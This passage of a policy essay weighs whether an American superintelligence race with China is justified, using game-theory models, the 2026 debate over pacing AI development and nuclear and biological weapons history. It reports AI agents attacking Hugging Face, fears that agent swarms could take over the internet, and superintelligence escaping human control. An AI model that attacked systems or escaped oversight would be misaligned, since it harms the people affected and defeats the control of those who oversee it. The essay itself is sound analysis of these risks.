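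China's rules for public AI services are compulsory, whereas the American accord is voluntary. The Chinese rules would do little about an accident during testing, but the United States has no binding federal limit on such testing either. Amodei is still asking for legislation on risk assessments, audits and speed. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that in early 2025 it dismissed most federal employees who worked on AI, including some who worked on safety, to cut costs.

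It is hard to know which political system would be quicker to stop a dangerous project. China's Communist Party wants to stay in power and can order a company to stop without passing a law. But officials in such a system may hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl, and an engineer who warned the public could go to prison. American engineers can speak out more freely, but their government may ignore their warnings.

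The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether an American or a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely to escape control. Both companies take safety seriously enough to investigate and publish such incidents, and a Chinese company might have kept quiet about them. Americans have the advantage in openness and probably in technical safety research, but no one has shown that this makes an American superintelligence much less likely to escape. The advantage would also have to be large enough to outweigh the danger of racing.

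Competition could cancel some of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the three companies kept to the same speed. But they speed up because each month of progress has become less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

### Who would control it, and what a lead is for

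The argument about political control is stronger, because the difference between the two governments is much clearer. The United States has contested elections and independent courts, while China is a one-party state, and many people outside China would therefore prefer an American victory. But Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A president who commanded a superintelligence might not need the consent of Congress, the courts or the army.

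Political control also matters only if someone stays in control. Here is another invented example, in which racing doubles the chance of losing control but halves the chance of a lasting dictatorship if control holds:

| Invented case | Chance of losing control | Chance of lasting dictatorship if control holds | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| China builds alone | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Both countries race | 20% | 15% | 32% |

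The American program is worth the danger if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if losing control is more than one and a half times as bad. Losing control could easily be that much worse if it ended in extinction, since people can sometimes recover from a dictatorship. The example also assumes that China would certainly build. If China were only 60 percent likely to build without an American program, the risk from an American halt would be 22 percent, and building would be the worse choice even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

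The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for using a lead to make AI safer. In 2024 he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would have to refrain from a preventive war while it fell behind. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to do this.

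The lead is also short, probably shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. Measures that lengthen the lead without speeding up frontier AI development, such as better security against theft or tighter chip controls, support this plan better than racing does. The leader also has to be willing to slow down and use its lead for alignment work, which will be hard if it believes that losing even a month would decide who dominates the world.

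Chinese officials can also make the lesser-evil argument, citing the American incidents and a president who opposes limits. In a preliminary analysis, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes a "Saviour's Trap" to differences in how much competitors invest in safety research. The name fits a race in which each government hurries because it trusts its own system more than its rival's. At most one of them can be right about whose system is safer, and hurrying leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

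## Does the rival's choice depend on ours?

If the independence premise is true, China would make the same decision about superintelligence whatever the United States did. In the formula, p (the chance that China builds if we build) would equal q (the chance that it builds if we abstain). But American politicians who defend their own program by pointing to China's treat the American decision as a response to China's. Vice President Vance, for example, worries about pausing because China might not pause, so by his own account the American decision depends partly on the Chinese one. To accept the independence premise, he would need a reason to think that Chinese leaders don't reason the same way about the United States.

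### Two games

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which represents how the racers see their situation, and revise its scores twice. The scores only rank the outcomes. The last column below isn't in their paper and takes the revisions one step further.

| What happens | Racers' view | A race is more dangerous | The prize is also smaller | Racing alone is also risky |
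|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The country holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rival with either of the first two sets of scores will race whatever we do, so p and q are both 1 and the independence premise is true.

The second revision lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. AI may improve in small steps, so that a country one step ahead can't dominate the one behind it. A losing rival can sabotage the leader's data centers or steal its models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think current security could not stop a determined state from stealing them. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that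 no country stayed in control.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is slightly too strong given its own numbers. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both score 3, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. But if racing alone is even a little worse than mutual restraint, for instance because the country's own system might escape, the result is a trust game, as in the last column, and each country prefers to do what the other does. A rival that saw us holding back, and expected us to continue, would hold back too. Then p would be 1 and q would be 0, so our program would add the entire risk of a two-sided race.

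Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on racing against an opponent that is certain to race, because they consider such an opponent unrealistic. One reason is that racing changes what the other side believes. A government that sees its rival racing may conclude that it must race to avoid domination, or may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes a rival's beliefs than that it changes what is actually in the rival's interest.

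### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing lead to a trust game. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care most about survival. But if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the winner as well as the loser.

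One danger of racing is war, because a nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to disable its nuclear deterrent might attack the rival's data centers or chip factories before the AI was finished. The country building the AI could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its maker, or let the few people who control it rule the country.

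Katzke and Futerman score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a two-sided race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If b is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected score of 10b and racing has an expected score of 2b + (1 − b), so restraint is better whenever b is above 1/9. With the scores in the last column of the table above, b must be above 1/2. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that a system for monitoring an agreement could work without being perfect.

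One of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would be just as bad for America as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with its own survival will then build. But the example supports only the disadvantage argument. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint would leave humanity with a 2 percent risk of a Chinese loss of control, whereas the American program alone brings a 10 percent risk.

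The weakness of *The Manhattan Trap* is that leaders may not share the beliefs that make the race a trust game. A president who expects a large military advantage but thinks the dangers are exaggerated will see the race as closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If Chinese leaders see it that way too, they will race whatever we do.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose between racing and pausing. Four variables determine the type of game and what the states do: the leader's advantage in capability, how much better it is to win than to lose safely, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build one. The model assumes that racing brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and that pausing brings none. The 15 percent comes from surveys in which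 between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

A pause in this model is a period of maximum safety, after which the state can still win. Pausing sets the state back 0.15 on the scale that measures the leader's advantage. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two enemies when losing is worth nothing to either and uncertainty is low. The harm from a catastrophe is given as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

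| Leader's advantage | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The fourth column is the most favorable to the replaceability argument. With an advantage of 0.2 and a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races whether or not the leader pauses, as the independence premise requires. Roussel and colleagues call this case, mentioned earlier, "Subversion".

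Even so, the leader's choice makes a large difference to the risk. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only the laggard races, the leader takes full precautions and still wins 62 percent of the time. Catastrophe can then happen only in the 38 percent of cases where the laggard wins, so its chance falls to 38 percent of 15 percent, or about 6 percent. By racing, the leader would add about 9 percentage points of risk without changing the laggard's decision.

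This result depends on whether the pause is permanent. If the leader stopped for good, the laggard would presumably win eventually, and the risk would be 15 percent whether the leader raced or not. Stopping would gain the world some time, but otherwise the replaceability argument would be right. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent American halt than against a slower and more careful American program.

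More uncertainty makes pausing easier, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. When the two states are level and uncertainty is low, both pause once the harm assigned to catastrophe is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 2.2. If uncertainty stays low but losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold is 5.9.

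Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a mutual pause looks limited now, but they argue that it is growing because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its model also has an important gap, because the states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and choose only once, so the laggard cannot reconsider after seeing the leader pause.

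### How restraint can change a rival's mind

A promise to slow down is easy to make, so a country that intends to race might make one too. A costly signal is an action that such a country would probably avoid, like delaying a valuable project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 30 percent chance that the United States will hold back. If a sincere country would promise restraint 90 percent of the time and a racing country would do so 60 percent of the time, hearing the promise should raise the officials' estimate only to 39 percent. If the United States instead sent a costly signal, which a sincere country would also send 90 percent of the time but a racing country only 10 percent, the estimate would rise to 79 percent. In the trust game that requires one-half confidence, only the costly signal would persuade China to hold back.

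The other side also has to be able to see the restraint. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centers, which satellites can spot. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman also discuss work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. Armies and companies use AI so widely that an agreement covering all of it would run into this problem, but the largest training projects are easier to separate from the rest. Separating them would become harder if developers learned to spread a project over many smaller sites.

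A state can also promise to hold back for as long as its rival does. If the rival believes the promise, its best reply in a trust game is to hold back as well. This is also safer for the state than an unconditional promise, because it can start building again if its rival does. But Katzke and Futerman consider a public pledge a fairly weak commitment, and they doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a threat to a country's survival. The arrangement depends instead on each side's ability to see when the other has started racing.

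Unlike a promise, evidence of danger can change a rival's mind even if the rival doesn't trust our intentions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the leader's advantage is 0.2, a laggard that rates the harm from a catastrophe at 3 will race against a pausing leader, but one that rates it at 4 will not. An American company that publishes a convincing account of how it lost control of a model might therefore do more to slow China down than a promise would. Chinese officials would have to believe the account, but their own researchers could try to reproduce the failure.

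In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country deters the others from building superintelligence by standing ready to sabotage their projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while but would not stop progress in algorithms and hardware. If projects became well enough protected against cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left. Like an offer of mutual restraint, the plan makes sense only if a rival's decision to build depends on what we do.

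### How restraint can fail

China might not believe that the United States had stopped, or might be unable to tell. American companies could close their largest training projects but keep looking for better algorithms, and satellites can't detect that research. Even if the United States sincerely stopped, a new president could reverse the decision.

A rival could also see restraint as weakness and try harder. In that case q would be higher than p, and American restraint would make a Chinese superintelligence more likely. The replaceability argument could still fail. With the starting figures from the earlier invented example, the risk is 14.5 percent if we build, but 12 percent if we refrain and this makes the rival certain to build, because two programs are more dangerous than one.

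Chinese leaders might also see American restraint as part of a plan to hold China down. They would have some reason to if the United States tightened its chip controls while offering to slow down. Tighter controls make China less likely to succeed, but they may also make it more determined to try. Suppose China is 60 percent likely to try and 50 percent likely to succeed if it does, so that q, the chance that it tries and succeeds, is 30 percent. If tighter controls cut its chance of success to 30 percent but raise the chance that it tries to 90 percent, q falls only to 27 percent, rather than the 18 percent it would reach if China were no more likely to try. A mutual slowdown that keeps China permanently behind is also worth less to China than one between equals, so China has less reason to hold back.

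### The September proposal

The 2026 debate partly tested whether a rival's choice depends on ours. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter.

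In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI development had been speeding up since about the summer, as AI helped build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need help from governments. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Training and technical progress would continue throughout, so the plan did not offer China a halt in American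 development.

The plan was also openly meant to keep the United States ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he again wanted chip controls, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation. Amodei sees these measures as making a slowdown safe for the democracies, but from Beijing they look like a proposal for China to slow down while it is behind.

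### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed calls for guardrails as a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump ruled out American restraint before anyone could find out how China would respond to it.

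The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays more of the newspaper's coverage. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

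A signal persuades people only if they can't easily think of a selfish reason for sending it. The Chinese critics correctly pointed to one, that the plan would preserve an American lead, which Amodei says himself. They were wrong to dismiss the safety concerns as a cover, because he has raised such concerns for years. Some Americans doubted his motives too. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele, quoted in The Week, summarized Amodei's pitch to investors as "buy the safety premium".

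The Week also cites CNN's John Liu, who found no indication that China would mirror an American slowdown. This is weak evidence for the independence premise, because the American government had not offered to slow down, so China had nothing to mirror. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down.

### What the companies did

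Competitors quickly copied the easiest part of the plan. Sam Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes the evaluators' limited access partly to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem between armies, but here it arose between companies and evaluators they had invited.

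Anthropic took a more expensive step on its own. On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It adds that the company had barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work.

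Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. It is therefore a costly signal of the kind described above, but it is short, and Anthropic can extend or end it at will.

It is too early to know whether a competitor will respond to Anthropic's delay. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company, and between mid-October and November 18 Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models. The September essay had therefore not led Google to stop releasing models, but these releases came before Anthropic announced the delay, so they are not evidence of how Google would react to it. *Wall Street Journal* columnist Tim Higgins, quoted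 in The Week, calls Anthropic's position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which a company that slows down alone falls behind OpenAI, and American companies that slow down together probably let China get ahead.

A law would deal with the first half of this problem, and Amodei now wants one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If all progress stopped during the wait, a single 90-day period would use up a quarter to half of a 6-to-12-month lead. The loss would actually be smaller, since people and older models could continue the research. A legal limit would also be easier for Chinese officials to see than a company's internal rule, and harder for an American company to abandon quietly.

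Amodei still thinks a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz takes this to mean a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He suspects Amodei would still oppose it. Amodei can't commit the US government to anything, but if the best-known American advocate of slowing down would oppose even a pause that China joined, Chinese officials have little reason to believe that American restraint depends on theirs.

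### The dialogue between the governments

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI before President Xi's visit to the United States in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

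That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said they would advance the dialogue when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

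After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It is unclear whether officials held a formal session of the dialogue by the November deadline. A limit on military decisions would also leave both countries free to develop superintelligence as fast as they liked.

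The dialogue shows that Beijing will respond to American proposals about AI, at least when they require little and apply equally to both sides. It does not show that China would slow down if America did. The dialogue may affect q mainly by giving both sides shared evidence of danger. If each government hears promptly when the other's AI systems escape control, and learns how the other tests them, both may come to think a catastrophe would be more likely or more harmful.

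This may have begun already. The warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion appeared in mid-November, about two months after Amodei's essay and the September summit. American warnings may have influenced it, though Chinese writers could have reached the same view by watching the technology improve.

Chinese officials have better evidence for doubting that the United States would reciprocate restraint than American officials have for doubting that China would. VOA reports that in Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". A verified Chinese halt would address his objection that guardrails benefit only China, but not the economic reasons he gave in Shenzhen for opposing limits.

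## What past weapons programs show

Neither superpower has yet tested how the other would respond to a halt in frontier AI, but governments have faced similar choices about nuclear and biological weapons. Historians can now compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. Five well-known cases show that a rival sometimes reciprocates restraint and sometimes cheats, but so few cases, all of them famous, can't establish how often either happens.

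### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb program began with fear of a German bomb. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) raised the possibility. Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American work on uranium. By June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton was warning that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists knew whatever the Americans knew, and his warning also supported the faster program he wanted.

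In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. In a summary for the Deutsches Museum, Walker describes how the physicist Werner Heisenberg persuaded German political leaders to keep funding uranium research by arguing that the Americans were probably doing it too.

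Germany scaled back its atomic bomb effort as the United States expanded its own. The German army decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942, at a meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, Heisenberg told a military delegation that he had doubts about the feasibility of a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as the end of the German bomb idea, though reactor research continued. That summer the Americans moved from research to industrial production. Their project cost about $2 billion and had some 125,000 workers at its peak in 1944. The German project cost roughly 10 million marks, a two-hundredth of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp,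 de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

Historians still argue about what the German scientists intended. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, called their work a nuclear weapons program and wrote that the scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb program and that its scientists never understood how a bomb would work. They think Germany might have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only with an aggressive effort from about mid-1940. Both sides agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required. The substitution premise was therefore false, because Germany would not have built the bomb during the war even if the United States had held back.

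American leaders could not have known this in 1942. At the end of 1943, British intelligence concluded that the German project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't rely on this until someone had explained away every report to the contrary. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. That November an Allied team searching captured laboratories found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The Americans continued work on their bomb, with Japan as the target.

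Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Other scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

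Rotblat's motives may not fully explain his departure. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British pushed him out. Groves worried about foreign scientists taking secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat also claimed that Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Brown and Wellerstein both find this plausible, though Wellerstein thinks the story is a little too perfect. If Groves did say it, Rotblat still stayed for another eight months.

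The Soviet Union responded more strongly to the American bomb than Germany did. Stalin approved a small atomic project during the war, after spies reported on British and American work and the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. After Hiroshima he turned it into a crash program, and the first Soviet bomb copied an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on. Walker doubts that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American bomb. It would probably have built one eventually, since the basic physics was public before the war, but American restraint could have delayed the Soviet bomb by years.

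### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks, some American scientists and officials called for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

The government's scientific advisers on nuclear weapons, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met that October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They hoped this would set an example, but their case did not depend on the Soviet Union following it. They argued that an American program would not deter the Russians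 from building a hydrogen bomb, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had found that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi judged other countries would very probably detect a test. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

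In January 1950, President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, against the recommendation of his scientific advisers. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to President Kennedy, described the decision in The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had combined the disadvantage argument with the substitution premise, writing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb and that American restraint would not prevent its development elsewhere. At a final seven-minute meeting, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" The advisers present nodded, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

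Truman's question addressed only part of what determines q, the chance that the rival builds if we abstain. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but not whether they would if both countries agreed not to test one. Nobody had prepared an answer to the second question, because Fermi and Rabi's proposal was never presented to him as an option. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had looked into the weaker idea that the Soviet Union might follow an American example of restraint without an agreement. According to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect this.

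Bundy concludes that Truman chose correctly between the alternatives he had, but that the United States may have missed a great opportunity by not proposing a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. He also cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' tests and calculated that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet test and still had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepts the technical point but thinks no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. York's article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, records the opposite view from 1949, that Soviet success was only a matter of time and that forgoing the weapon meant becoming a second-class power at best.

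Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was under way at least 19 months before Truman's announcement. In June 1948, the government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to help study the weapon, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

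This is good evidence that a unilateral American halt would not have stopped Stalin. It is weaker evidence that the two programs were independent, because Soviet scientists knew from Fuchs and from public statements that Americans were interested in the weapon. Sakharov, a physicist, was also guessing how Stalin would have reacted to an offer the United States never made. Stalin might have rejected a test ban too, but unlike a unilateral halt, a ban would have given him something in return for stopping.

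The United States set off its first large fusion explosion in November 1952, and the Soviet Union took three years to test a comparable design. People often say it caught up within ten months, but the Soviet bomb of 1953 was a different and less advanced type, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that it is still unclear how Soviet scientists found the comparable design. Some writers suspect that they learned about it from the fallout of the American test, but Soviet veterans denied this. If they did, the American program would have sped up the Soviet one, even though Stalin had decided to build the weapon anyway.

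### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. He later extended the policy to toxins, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile. Nixon hoped to set an example, but he didn't make the decision conditional on Soviet behavior.

The United States gave up little by this decision. Biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably, and the country already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

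The Soviet Union and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection system. At about the same time, the Soviet government began greatly expanding its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on Soviet biological weapons, including smallpox, plague and strains of bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

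In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected the truth but had no detailed account of the program until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The reasons for the expansion are less certain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the program, describe how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He also wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which had fallen far behind the West. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no program there.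 The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence strengthened this belief by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American program. Historians haven't established whether those reports influenced the decision to expand.

This is the strongest historical case for the replaceability argument. The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union promised to stop but expanded its program. In the formula, p and q were both 1. American restraint may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret Soviet program would have had no American equivalent.

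The equivalence premise still fails, because a continued American program would have had its own accidents. Three workers at Fort Detrick, the main American research center, died of infections they caught there between 1951 and 1964. A continued program would also have trained more people to make biological weapons, and produced more stocks and knowledge for others to steal. American restraint did not prevent the accident at Sverdlovsk, but it probably made a similar accident in the United States less likely.

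Giving up biological weapons didn't leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets secretly kept developing them through Biopreparat, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state that gave up frontier AI might not have such a substitute. The American experience therefore understates the disadvantage that state could face if its rival cheated.

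### Nuclear testing

Efforts to stop nuclear testing failed once and succeeded once within five years. By early November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each had made only a separate promise to stop, and the negotiations soon stalled over how to detect small underground explosions. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would test only if the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

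In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told a meeting of officials and scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. Only Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and damage international security. Khrushchev overruled him, and Sakharov helped prepare the tests.

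The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and it began the next day. It set off more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. A test series that large takes months to plan, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it was still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April.

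Khrushchev had several possible motives for breaking the moratorium. He wanted to look strong over Berlin, his weapons designers had new bombs to test, and the French tests gave him an excuse. Historians disagree about which mattered most. But he resumed testing openly. Soviet scientists couldn't have hidden large explosions in the atmosphere, and no good evidence has emerged that they secretly tested before September 1961. Restraint worked for almost three years, and the Americans knew at once when it ended.

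Kennedy tried again in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also spoke with unusual respect about the Soviet people. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and in early July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty later that month. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without sending inspectors. In 1949, Fermi and Rabi had proposed relying on the same kind of detection.

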